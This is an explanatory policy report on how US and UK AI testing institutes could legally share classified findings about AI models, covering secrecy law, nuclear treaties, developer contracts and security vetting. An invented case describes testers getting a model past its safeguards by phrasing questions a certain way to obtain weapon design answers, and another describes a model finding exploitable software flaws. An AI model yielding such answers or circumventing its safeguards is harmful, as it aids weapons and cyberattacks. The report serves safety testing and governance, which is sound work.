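The partnership outlasted the renaming of both institutes and the change of government in each country. In September 2025 Trump signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain that covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between CAISI and the British institute, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). The institutes are to share best practice in measuring AI models and developing standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff.

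Unlike in 2024, the description doesn't mention safety research or explicitly promise a joint test. The plan to exchange staff is firmer than in 2024, when it was only something to "explore". The legal form has changed little. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* calls the two governments "Participants", a term officials often choose for agreements not meant to be legally binding. In December 2025 newspapers reported that the US had suspended the deal because of trade disputes.

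In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Under the 2024 memorandum, agreements like these partly determine what CAISI can tell the British institute about the companies' models.

The institutes continued to publish together in 2026, including a July assessment of Kimi K3. Because that model was Chinese, neither institute needed an American developer's cooperation. Access to unreleased American models was less reliable. In September, Anthropic left the British institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. By October, the institute was testing new American models again. Testers can still find weaknesses after a model's release,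 but the developer can no longer fix them before the public starts using it. OpenAI and Anthropic made such pre-release fixes in 2025.

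## Which secrets may legally pass between Washington and London?

The 2024 memorandum on AI did not change secrecy law, so the two governments need some other legal basis for sharing a classified finding about a model. For most secrets, the American agency that produced the information can approve its release to Britain. Nuclear weapons information can be shared only under a separate treaty, mainly through the US Energy Department and Britain's Ministry of Defence. Even when secrecy law allows a transfer, a contract with the model's developer can forbid it.

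The rules for sharing signals intelligence and nuclear secrets diverged in 1946. In March, Britain and the United States signed the agreement on signals intelligence now known as UKUSA. In August, President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from American nuclear weapons information even though British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. For most of the next twelve years, the two countries shared intercepted messages while Britain developed its own bomb largely alone.

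### How an American agency releases a secret

A classification level shows how much harm a disclosure could do, and a handling caveat beside it shows who may receive the information. NOFORN bars release to any foreign national. REL TO lists the countries that may receive the information, so an agency would mark a Secret report for Britain "SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR". ORCON requires a recipient to ask the originating agency before passing the information on. A British official with the right clearance and a need to know could read a Top Secret report marked for release to Britain, but not a Confidential one marked NOFORN.

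Agencies can apply different markings to different parts of one document. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires them to mark which portions are classified and at what level. A test report could therefore include a paragraph releasable to Britain stating that a model had failed, and a paragraph marked NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) explaining how the testers knew. If only a small part of a document is classified, the order requires officials to move that part to a separate addendum where practicable.

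Anyone who rewords or summarises classified information, including a tester, must carry its markings forward to the new document. A leak doesn't automatically declassify information, so an official may still be unable to discuss something that has appeared in a newspaper. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It also lets people with authorised access challenge a classification they think is wrong.

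An agency needs authority under the national disclosure policy, whose basic principles date from 1971, before it can mark military information for release. The release must fit American foreign policy and military security, and bring the United States a clearly defined benefit. The recipient must be able and willing to protect the information, and the agency may release no more than the purpose requires. These principles also apply to Britain, although it meets them more easily than less friendly governments do.

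Few officials can approve the release of classified information to a foreign government. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5230.11*, an official with delegated authority may release only information that originated in the part of the department they represent, and only up to the classification level set for such releases. Only the secretary and deputy secretary have original authority to make exceptions, and the secretary has delegated this power to an interagency committee. Aftergood (2017), in *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments*, notes that unauthorised disclosure to a foreign official may be espionage, but that agencies request and receive exceptions, even for countries that are not allies.

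The committee's authority covers only classified military information, which limits its role in AI tests. A declassified CIA note about the committee calls the word "military" the key to understanding its role. Intelligence agencies have their own disclosure rules and officials, and civilian agencies may need another procedure. In the 1970s, staff at the NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power, proposed sharing secrets abroad only after consulting the State Department, finding a "net advantage" to national security and signing an agreement with the foreign agency.

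It is unclear whether CAISI has a comparable procedure. It leads unclassified tests, so most of the secrets it receives probably belong to other agencies. It would need those agencies' consent, or some other legal authority, to share them with its British partner.

### What Britain promises in return

Britain must protect the classified information it receives from the United States and may not pass it to a third country without American consent. The second duty, called originator control, also binds the United States when Britain is the source. The US State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information* shows that the two countries' military chiefs had accepted both duties by August 1948.

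In January 1950, officials agreed on a "full and frank interchange to the greatest practicable degree" of classified military information, but either government could exempt a newly developed field by notifying the other.

The 1950 papers also cover who owns a secret that both countries have worked on, a question that a joint AI test could raise. American information did not become joint property just because Washington had sent it to London. A board of American and British officials had to agree unanimously before either country could give jointly developed information to a third country.

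By the same reasoning, a secret American benchmark would stay American after British testers had used it, but one that the two governments wrote together would need the consent of both. This is an analogy with old military rules and may not describe how either institute works now. It suggests that officials should settle who owns joint test questions before anyone writes them.

The central agreement on protecting ordinary classified information is the General Security Agreement of 14 April 1961. Later agreements refer to it instead of setting out new security rules. For example, the US government said in a diplomatic note that people with British clearances may receive classified American defence items, including technical data, in accordance with the 1961 agreement. The agreement covers how to protect a secret once someone has decided to send it, so an official who wants to send one still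 needs a release decision.

A US–UK agreement covering chemical and biological weapons, signed on 3 July 2002, comes closer to the work of testing models. Its text appears in the UK government's *Co-operation in Research and Development of Weapons Detection and Protection-Related Technologies* (2005). The US Energy Department and Britain's defence secretary run it. It allows specialists to exchange technical data, carry out joint experiments, use each other's facilities and work at each other's laboratories. The 1961 agreement governs any classified information they exchange. The 2002 agreement renews automatically every five years unless either side gives notice, so if neither has ended it, the present term runs until July 2027.

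This agreement covers research on detecting chemical and biological weapons and protecting people against them. It does not mention AI, but Energy Department laboratories and Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, could plausibly use it to compare some secret results about models. Officials would also need an implementing arrangement with rules for classified information. A test of whether a model recognises signs of a weapons project fits the agreement better than a test of how well it helps to make a weapon.

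### What UKUSA covers

The Five Eyes alliance grew out of the UKUSA agreement, which, according to the NSA, Britain and the United States later extended to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The original text covers work on foreign communications, including interception, codebreaking, translation and the study of how foreign organisations communicate. The two countries agreed to exchange the products of this work and to keep the agreement secret.

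The agencies could adapt parts of the arrangement without a new treaty. The *UKUSA Agreement* (1955) records that, while the two sides prepared a general revision, the directors of the NSA and GCHQ were to decide jointly what changes several of its appendices needed. This flexibility helps explain why an agreement from the age of radio remained useful for so long.

UKUSA's original text doesn't clearly cover a finding about an American company's AI model, because such a finding is not obviously a product of foreign communications. Intelligence about how foreign hackers use a model fits much better. The declassified papers stop in the 1950s and early 1960s, and later arrangements between the agencies may cover more. The agreement connects the NSA and GCHQ, so the AI Security Institute would receive the information from GCHQ, and only if the NSA's markings or later consent allowed it.

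### Why nuclear information needs its own treaty

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of this material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. No official has to decide to classify Restricted Data, and the executive order on classification does not override the act.

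The act also allows the United States to share Restricted Data with another country only under an agreement for cooperation that meets the act's conditions. The same limit applies to Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and is still classified despite its name. An intelligence agreement is not enough, so an NSA official who learned a nuclear secret could not send it to GCHQ merely because the two agencies exchange other Top Secret material every day.

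For Britain, the necessary agreement is the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958. Its preamble notes that both countries had made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, which repeats a condition that the act sets for sharing weapon design information. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (2024) gives the full text with all its amendments. It lets the two governments exchange nuclear and related information that they jointly decide is necessary for:

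- developing defence plans;
- training people to use nuclear weapons and defend against them;
- evaluating what potential enemies could do with nuclear weapons;
- developing delivery systems for the weapons; and
- researching, developing or designing military reactors.

A separate clause covers information that would improve the other country's ability to design, develop or make nuclear weapons. Under that clause, the sending government decides what is necessary after consulting the recipient. For every exchange, the sender must also conclude that cooperation will promote its own security without unreasonable risk, and follow its internal approval process.

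The governments amended the agreement on 25 July 2024, almost four months after they signed the memorandum on AI. The changes took effect on 14 November, according to a library record of the *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom*. The best-known change removed an expiry date for transfers of nuclear materials and equipment. The exchange of information is less permanent, because either government can end the main clause on it with one year's notice. Ending the whole agreement requires the consent of both governments.

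A less noticed change matters more for AI. The UK government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024) added that the five purposes include the security of each country's nuclear weapons establishment and "support of nuclear threat reduction capabilities". The treaty defines the first term but not the second.

### Does testing a commercial AI model fall within the treaty?

The treaty does not mention artificial intelligence. Neither government is known to have said publicly whether the treaty covers testing a commercial model, so any answer is an interpretation.

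The new wording on threat reduction is a reason to include such tests. If a model could help a hostile government or a terrorist group design a nuclear weapon, finding and fixing that weakness would reduce a nuclear threat in the ordinary sense of the term. The preamble also warns about the spread of weapons technology to "State and sub-State actors". A test can also contribute to an evaluation of potential enemies, because access to a helpful model may increase what an enemy can do.

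But the governments added the sentence "for the avoidance of doubt", which suggests that they meant to clarify the five existing purposes rather than create a sixth. A lawyer could argue that a test must still serve defence planning or one of the other four purposes. The treaty also limits a recipient, such as Britain, to using the information for defence plans, including the evaluation of potential enemies, unless the treaty specifically authorises another use or the governments agree on a civil one. It is not obvious that telling an American company to repair its chatbot would count as using the information for defence plans.

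The purpose of a test probably matters more than the type of system tested. A study of whether a model would help an enemy build a weapon has a good claim to fall within the treaty, while a general review of whether the model is safe to sell has a weak one. Since the two governments decide jointly what is necessary, they could settle most doubtful cases by agreement. The American decision on whether to release a particular secret is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the treaty's scope.

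Another difficulty is that the AI Security Institute and CAISI, which share information under the 2024 memorandum, are not the bodies through which nuclear secrets normally move. The treaty gives a special position to the US Energy Department and the British Ministry of Defence, but not to these two bodies. It defines a "person" broadly enough to include companies and government agencies, but excludes the Department and the Ministry from that definition.

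### British secrecy law and the duty of equal protection

Criminal law still protects American information after it reaches London. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant or government contractor commits an offence by disclosing confidential information from another state without authority, if the disclosure is damaging. The information's confidentiality or contents can be enough for a court to infer that damage was likely. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The National Security Act 2023, which replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, sets much heavier penalties for people who obtain or disclose protected information for a foreign power.

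The Mutual Defence Agreement also places duties on the British government itself. Britain must protect classified nuclear information at least as strictly as the two countries' security arrangements required when the treaty took effect. It must protect sensitive but unclassified information at least as well as the United States does.

Britain has no Confidential level, so for the purposes of the treaty the governments count British information as classified if it is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or higher. They have also agreed to set special procedures for protecting OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material in the United States. A House of Commons Library briefing, quoted in UK Defence Journal's *Britain proposes removing expiry date from UK-US nuke pact* (2024), described many of the 2024 changes as minor technical ones, some of which reflected the two countries' different classifications.

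The American sender can also specify which categories of people may see the information and impose any other limits on distribution that it thinks necessary. In 1950 the two governments left each other free to employ people from third countries on work with shared military secrets. But under the present nuclear treaty, Washington could, for example, restrict a file to cleared British nationals at AWE, which designs Britain's warheads.

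Both governments must also review any publication that uses or derives from information exchanged under the treaty. The AI Security Institute publishes much of its work, so accepting a nuclear secret could give the US government a say over a later British report.

### When a developer's contract forbids sharing

A developer's confidentiality agreement can stop a transfer even when both governments want it. According to the UK government's summary, the 2024 memorandum leaves such agreements in force. A US statute also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

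President Trump's executive order of June 2026 makes government access to models subject to confidentiality, intellectual property and "nondisclosure requirements", according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Trump Signs Modified AI Executive Order Behind Closed Doors* (2026). It is unclear how these requirements apply to allied governments, because the White House has not published the framework that sets them out.

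A developer can allow its confidential information to reach the British institute by naming the institute in its contract, by consenting to a particular transfer, or by sharing the information directly, as Anthropic did with details of its safeguards in 2025. The developer's consent covers only its own information, so it can't authorize the release of US government secrets.

### An invented case: a nuclear weakness

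Suppose scientists at an American nuclear weapons laboratory are testing a company's unreleased model. They find that if they phrase questions a certain way, they can get around its safeguards and obtain a correct answer about weapon design. They want to warn the AI Security Institute.

Their report contains the method of phrasing, the model's answer, their judgement that the answer is right, and the model's name. A refusal at one of the approval steps below may block only some of these.

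| Gate | Who decides | On what ground | What could still go after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | The laboratory's classification officers, using Energy Department guides | Whether any part is Restricted Data or otherwise secret | The parts that are neither, such as a method of phrasing that works on any subject |
| Treaty purpose | The two governments jointly | Whether Britain needs the information for a purpose in the Mutual Defence Agreement | Non-nuclear parts, under another arrangement |
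| American release | The Energy Department, with other agencies where the law requires | Whether sharing would help American security without unreasonable risk | A less detailed summary, or advice that Britain should test the model |
| British recipient | The US government sets limits, and the Ministry of Defence applies them | Who has the right clearance and a need to know | A warning that Washington has approved for the institute |
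| Developer's consent | The developer, or government lawyers if the contract already covers the point | Confidentiality terms and trade secret law | A general description without the company's information |
| Use and publication | Britain, with American consent where the treaty requires it | Limits on use, onward transfer and publication | The institute's own independent results |

In a classification review, the scientists' judgement is the most sensitive part of the report because it would confirm a nuclear secret. The phrasing method may be much easier to release. The laboratory could test it on a harmless subject and, if it still worked, send Britain that version.

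Whether the two governments agreed that Britain's request fit the treaty's purpose would depend partly on how Britain explained it. Asking what a hostile group could do with the model would fit the text better than asking whether the product is ready for sale. If the governments could not agree, the treaty would not stop them from sharing the ordinary classified parts of the report under other arrangements, which it expressly leaves open. Those arrangements can't be used to share Restricted Data unless American law allows it.

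The Energy Department could still refuse to release the finding if, for instance, the model's answer touched on an American design that Britain has never seen. It could instead suggest that AWE ask the model some nuclear questions. AWE's scientists might then find the weakness themselves and judge the answer from their own knowledge. Their result might still contain American information, because decades of exchange have mixed it into British expertise, and that information would remain under American control.

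If the department approves the release only for the Ministry of Defence and AWE, neither can brief the institute informally. They would have to ask Washington to clear a short warning, such as "the safeguards on this model need urgent attention". The institute could then test the safeguards more thoroughly, but it would not learn how serious the nuclear weakness was. It also could not ask the laboratory to vouch for the finding, because under the treaty the sender does not guarantee that its information is accurate or complete.

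The developer's confidentiality barrier is the easiest to get around. The method of phrasing and the name of the model involve the company's confidential information, so the laboratory might ask the company to call the institute directly. If the company refused, the warning could be slowed, because a description such as "an unreleased American model" would tell British testers little. The testers might still guess which company it was, since there are few leading developers.

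Finally, the institute would have to keep the American secret out of its published work unless both governments had reviewed the text. It could still publish results from its own tests on harmless subjects if they did not derive from the secret.

The treaty sets no deadline for any of these decisions. An approval that takes two months might be less useful than a refusal after two days, because the public could already be using the model by then. British negotiators raised a similar concern in 1950, when they asked the joint board on military information to work quickly and to consider "factors wider than security alone".

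### The same case with a cyber weakness

Suppose instead that the NSA discovers that the model can find and exploit a serious, undisclosed flaw in widely used business software. The finding contains no nuclear information, so neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the Mutual Defence Agreement applies.

The NSA produced the finding, so its officials can decide whether releasing it would benefit the United States and whether Britain can protect it. If they approve, they can mark it for release to Britain and send it over an existing secure network to GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre already works with the AI Security Institute. If the NSA has limited the finding to GCHQ, the centre must ask the NSA before telling the institute. The developer's contract still applies, and the institute still can't publish the secret.

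The NSA might refuse to tell Britain about a software flaw because it wants to keep using the flaw against foreign targets, or because the finding would reveal how it tests models. It could still send general defensive advice. It could also decide to have the flaw repaired, and British companies that use the software could then install the same repair as American ones without the NSA sharing any secret. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes a Treasury-led clearinghouse that is to check software flaws and coordinate the distribution of repairs.

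The institute would not learn from a repair that an AI model had found the flaw, or that the model might find others. But a hint would be more useful here than in the nuclear case. If the institute had access to the model and learned only that the model's cyber skills needed further testing, its staff could run the model in a practice network and see whether an attack worked. With the same hint about nuclear weapons, they would still need AWE to tell them whether the model's answers were right.

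## Who can be cleared to take part in a classified test?

An agency that agrees to share a secret can show it only to people with the right clearance. The United States generally clears only its own citizens. Britain gives more weight to how long a person has lived in the country and clears some foreigners at the lower levels, but its clearance for regular work with TOP SECRET material goes largely to British nationals. Each government usually accepts the other's assurance that one of its officials has a clearance, but that doesn't determine which files the official may read.

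### American clearances

President Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12968 lets agencies grant clearances only to US citizens, with narrow exceptions. Naturalised citizens qualify, but permanent residents do not. Investigators check an applicant's records and interview people who know them. Officials then weigh factors such as debts, drug use and close ties to foreigners. A second nationality does not automatically disqualify an American.

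The main exception for foreigners is limited access. An agency with a compelling reason may let a foreign employee with special expertise see classified information needed for a particular project. The employee can't see anything at a higher level than the United States would release to their country, and the agency must be able to investigate the previous ten years of their background. For contractors' employees, federal rules cap limited access at the Secret level and exclude intelligence information and Restricted Data.

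The Energy Department grants its own clearances for nuclear work. Its Q clearance covers Restricted Data up to Top Secret. The lower L clearance covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level and ordinary classified information up to Secret. A Top Secret clearance therefore wouldn't by itself allow an NSA specialist to join a nuclear-related AI test at one of the department's laboratories.

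### Clearances for companies

An American company's employees can work with classified information only if the company has a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company can be trusted with secrets. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company for a specific piece of work. The company's most senior managers also need personal clearances.

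Officials also examine foreign ownership, control or influence by looking at a company's shareholders, lenders, directors and sources of income. A company with foreign investors may still satisfy officials by keeping a foreign owner's directors out of classified work, or by handing that owner's voting rights to cleared American citizens.

A developer doesn't need a facility clearance to give the government its own model. It needs one if its staff will read classified results or maintain the model inside a classified network, even if they work only on government premises. A US facility clearance can't cover an office abroad. Google DeepMind has an American parent company but is based in London, so its British staff would generally need British clearances, and a US agency would have to release the particular findings to Britain.

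Britain has a similar system, called Facility Security Clearance. British firms usually don't need clearance to bid for government work. If a defence contract requires access to secrets, the Ministry of Defence's project team starts the vetting, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Sandher-Jones, 2026, *Defence*).

### British vetting and the institute's job notices

The UK government's *National security vetting* explains what each level allows and which checks it involves. The table's residence periods are the usual minimums listed on the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page.

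| Level | What it allows | Main checks added at this level | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), not a formal clearance | OFFICIAL information | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None given |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Work near people or sites at risk of attack, or with information useful to terrorists | Security questionnaire, spent convictions, records of the Security Service (MI5) | 2 years or more |
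| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET material, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Credit history | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | Full review of finances, detailed interview, interviews with referees | 10 years or more |

A few posts require enhanced versions of SC or DV. Some people need SC or DV to handle another country's classified material, so a British tester may need a higher clearance for American files than for the rest of the job.

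An employer or government body must sponsor any application for a British clearance, and it owns the clearance afterwards. UK Security Vetting's guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, says interviews usually last about three hours. They cover loyalty, money, family, foreign travel, political views and anything that might expose the person to bribery or blackmail.

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or permanent residents. Some jobs require no national security vetting.

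Requirements vary between teams. The notice *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* requires only BPSS, with a strong preference for people eligible for CTC. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* notice requires SC and a willingness to undergo DV.

The strictest of these notices is the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* notice for its chemical and biological team, reposted on a jobs site. The scientist will help define which AI capabilities would signal increased risk. The job requires DV because of the "sensitivity of our work", and the scientist must keep the clearance to keep the job. The institute is usually open to foreign applicants, but it makes an exception here because DV is "largely restricted to UK nationals".

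This contrast is consistent with the cyber team having less need for secret records. The institute's practice is also stricter than the general practice described in UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* (October 2025), which says that relatively few government posts are now reserved for UK nationals.

### How long clearance takes

The best official American figures on clearance times come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the US government. They cover the fastest 90 per cent of cases, from the start of the application to the final decision. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported separate official averages for defence contractors' staff, who would include a developer's engineers working on a Pentagon contract.

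| US measure | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Same measure, April to June 2026 (projected) | 146 days | 82 days |
| Government target | 75 days | 40 days |
| Contractors' staff, average of all initial cases | 243 days | 197 days |

The contractor figures look much worse partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases. For a contractor's Top Secret clearance, the investigation took 97 days on average, and officials then took another 126 days to decide.

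All these numbers are approximate. GAO, Congress's auditor, has found that official data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight. For April to June 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's main report shows about 121,000 pending investigations, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows more than 152,000. The two may count different types of case, but both show a rise, which could lengthen waiting times.

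Britain does not publish current waiting times. A Cabinet Office minister told Parliament in April that UK Security Vetting was meeting its targets, but that detailed figures could prejudice national security (Jarvis, 2026, *Defence*). Australia, a close intelligence partner of both countries, publishes its waiting times. Its vetting agency, AGSVA, reports a median of 184 days over the past year for its highest clearance level.

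The last detailed figures on British vetting times are in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). The targets were 25 days for CTC and SC clearances and 95 days for DV. In November 2022, the service met them in only 36 per cent of CTC and SC cases and 54 per cent of DV cases. Ministers say a recovery programme fixed the problem by April 2024. The targets may have changed since the report.

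Even the target times for granting clearances are too long for a pre-deployment test. The voluntary review under Trump's June 2026 order lasts at most 30 days. A tester who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the first day of a 30-day review would receive it 45 days after the review ended if processing met the 75-day target, or 116 days after if it took 146 days.

Agencies therefore have to staff these tests with people who already have clearances. Moving an existing clearance to a new employer within the War Department takes about two days. The TRAINS Taskforce helps because CAISI can use it to borrow cleared specialists from other agencies. About 80 per cent of people undergoing American vetting start work before it is finished, on a preliminary decision, according to the council's incomplete data, but this doesn't necessarily give them access to classified information.

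### Recognition, visits and secondments

When a British official visits a classified American site, Britain confirms to the United States that the official has a clearance at a stated level. The two governments' security arrangements allow the host to rely on that confirmation, so the official does not normally apply for an American clearance.

To arrange a visit to a US defence site, the British embassy in Washington normally sends a request giving the visitor's name, nationality, clearance, dates and purpose. The host decides whether it wants the visit, and its disclosure officials decide what the visitor may see. American officials who visit secret British sites need similar approval from Britain.

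A secondment needs more detailed terms because the official will be there every day. The US Defense Department sets out in writing what a foreign official on a long assignment may see. It distinguishes a liaison officer, who represents the home government, from an exchange officer, who works for the host and must not be used to send information home. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has its own approval process for foreign visitors.

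A host government that recognizes a person's clearance accepts only the other government's vetting of that person. It must still decide whether the person has a need to know for each file. Foreign vetting also does not remove a NOFORN marking. Only the originating agency can lift the marking or approve a version for release.

The visitor's employer matters as well as their nationality. If an American citizen worked for the British institute, giving them a NOFORN report for that job would mean giving it to a foreign government.

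### Three invented cases

Suppose Britain seconds a DV-cleared official to CAISI to work on cyber tests. The official could help with unclassified tests and read Top Secret findings that are marked for release to Britain and relevant to the work. The official would have to leave the room when colleagues discuss a NOFORN finding, and could not read a file on chemical weapons, even a releasable one, because the cyber work doesn't require it.

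These obstacles would remain even if the official had a higher clearance. The originating agency would have to approve a releasable version of the NOFORN finding. CAISI would have to give the official a task that required the chemical file, and any release of nuclear weapons data would have to satisfy the Mutual Defence Agreement. The developer's contract might also need to allow a foreign official to see the developer's confidential information. Even with access, the official couldn't simply send what they learned to London.

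The second person is an Indian citizen with US permanent residence who designed the safeguards of an American company's model. She may know the model better than any government tester. If the testers find a weakness and classify their report, she can't read it, though she can see the company's own records and any unclassified summary. In June 2026, a separate American ban on foreign access to models covered even companies' own foreign staff.

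If an agency badly needed her help, it could consider giving her limited access, but only up to the level that the United States would release to India. It would take longer for her to become a US citizen, usually after at least five years as a permanent resident, and then get a clearance through an employer with a facility clearance. It would be quicker for the agency to write her a summary of what to fix, as the NNSA did for Anthropic with its list of nuclear risk indicators.

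The third is a Brazilian chemist who has lived in Britain for three years and works at the AI Security Institute. He has probably lived there long enough for SC. If his post required it and he passed, he could read relevant SECRET files that were not limited to British nationals. He could read American files only if their release terms allowed it. He couldn't take the institute's DV post on chemical and biological risks. He would usually need seven more years of residence to apply for DV, and probably British citizenship.

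A colleague who was born in Brazil but has lived in London as a British citizen for 15 years would not face those obstacles. Vetting officers would still ask about relatives and connections abroad. Britain's Alan Turing Institute asks applicants for one comparable security post to state both their current nationality and their nationality at birth. A British-born scientist returning from eight years at a Californian university might have more trouble with the residence requirement than the Brazilian-born colleague.

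### What strict vetting costs

Every clearance requirement reduces the number of people who can do the work, and AI testing already draws on a small group of specialists. Leading developers recruit from around the world. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the British institute's technical staff its most critical asset and points out that the institute pays less than private companies. The advertised package for the chemical and biological post ranged from £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority.

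Waiting makes recruitment harder. UK Security Vetting advises applicants not to leave their jobs until they have their clearance. A researcher with an offer from an AI company could start there months earlier. The American council believes that many qualified people have given up on government jobs because of the vetting process, though it gives no figure. A British minister was asked in December 2025 how vetting delays affected recruitment and projects. He replied that the service was meeting its targets (Jarvis, 2025, *Government Departments*), which doesn't show how many people never applied.

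Classification harms safety most when a developer's experts can't read the findings on their own model. They may have to fix a weakness from a vague description and then ask cleared testers to check the result. If the fix fails, they may not be allowed to know why. If the release date is a few weeks away, they might have time for only one or two attempts.

An uncleared specialist may also notice a mistake that a cleared team missed. For instance, the model may have failed because the testers set up its tools badly. The engineer who built those tools could spot this at once from the full record of the test, but not from the verdict alone.

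### Why governments still insist on it

A dishonest tester could do unusual harm because the same person might have access to an unreleased model without its safeguards, the questions that reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and the answers. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to recruit such a person, or to pressure any relatives who live under its control. Developers also benefit from vetting because they trust testers with some of their most valuable information.

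One mistaken assurance about a person's trustworthiness can harm cooperation between Britain and the United States, as the case of Klaus Fuchs showed. Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who became a British subject in 1942, joined the British team working on the American atomic bomb. American officials relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, but he was passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. His arrest in February 1950 damaged talks on restoring nuclear cooperation, and the two countries did not reach a full agreement until 1958. If a British tester leaked an American finding about an AI model, the United States might likewise restrict what it shared with other British testers.

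The Fuchs case is weaker support for rules based on nationality, because citizenship and long residence make a person's past easier to check but don't guarantee loyalty. Theodore Hall, who also gave the Soviets secrets from the bomb project, was born in New York. Jack Teixeira, an American airman with a Top Secret clearance, posted secret documents online before his arrest in 2023.

Vetting results also become less informative as they age. Britain formally reviews DV clearances after no more than seven years and SC clearances after no more than ten, although a department can do so earlier. The United States has largely replaced periodic reviews with continuous automated checks of records. The prime minister commissioned a review of what the British system should learn from the case of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington, according to the UK government's *Vetting Review Terms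 of Reference* (2026).

Strict vetting is easiest to justify for people who handle the secret files, and much harder to justify for those who build practice networks or run open benchmarks. The British institute's job notices broadly follow this division. The easiest improvements would be to clear a few engineers at each major developer before a test begins, and to have testers write the unclassified summary alongside the secret report. Neither step would require an agency to lower its standards, though engineers cleared in the United States would nearly always have to be US citizens.

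## Which other governments can take part?

The United States has agreements on protecting classified information with many governments besides Britain's, so it could share findings about AI models with any of them. But there is no public record of another government's AI institute testing an American model before its release. Ten members of an international network, including the US and Britain, have organised three joint exercises, but these used published test material and mostly models that anyone could download.

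### Nine candidates compared

In the table, a security agreement is a standing arrangement for protecting classified information. Governments don't publish all such agreements, so one may exist even where the entry is uncertain.

| Candidate | Testing body | Agreement with US | Agreement with Britain | Domestic clearances | Documented test of an unreleased American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
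| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | None public |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | None public; government given Mythos for cyber defence |
| New Zealand | None in the network | Yes | Yes | Yes | None public |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes, extended in 2025 | None public; government given Mythos for cyber defence |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | None public; reportedly due to get Mythos |
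| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | None public |
| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | Yes | Yes | Yes | None public; reportedly due to get Mythos |
| Germany | None of its own in the network | Yes | Yes | Yes | None public; reportedly due to get Mythos |
| EU AI Office | The Office itself | Yes, through the EU | Yes, through the EU | Member states vet its staff | None public; a separate EU agency tested Mythos 5 after its launch |

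A government can use Anthropic's Mythos to repair its own networks without measuring how much the model would help an attacker, so having access to it is not the same as testing its safety. In June 2026, Anthropic offered an early version that it had not released to the public to organisations in 15 more countries so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* reports that the organisations included the Australian government, and cites a Financial Times list that also named France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

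Australia has the clearest route to a proper test. iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government* reports that the country's memorandum with Anthropic provides for joint safety evaluations, and compares it to the company's agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. No results have been published under the Australian agreement.

The governments with the best access to secrets do not always have the most testing experience. New Zealand is in the Five Eyes alliance but has no institute in the network. Singapore, which is outside the alliance, has led much of the network's testing. France is the only country in the table that designs its own nuclear warheads, so its scientists could grade a model's answers about weapon design without any American information, though they would still need access to the model.

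### How the tiers work

Canada, Australia and New Zealand can receive cyber and intelligence findings most easily, because their agencies already exchange such material with the NSA. An American agency can mark a document "REL TO USA, FVEY" to release it to all the Five Eyes countries, or list only some of them in the marking.

Five Eyes membership gives no right to nuclear weapons data, and only Britain has the separate agreement needed to receive weapon design information. Australia can receive American information about submarine reactors under the AUKUS partnership, and NATO members receive some nuclear information for defence planning. Neither arrangement would give testers the information they need to check a model's answers about a bomb.

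The other governments in the table rely mainly on general security agreements. Like Britain's 1961 agreement, these don't require anyone to share classified information, so Japan could meet every condition in its agreement and still receive no information about a particular model. Several of the agreements, including Japan's, also cover only military or defence-related information, so a civilian institute's finding about power station software might need a different arrangement.

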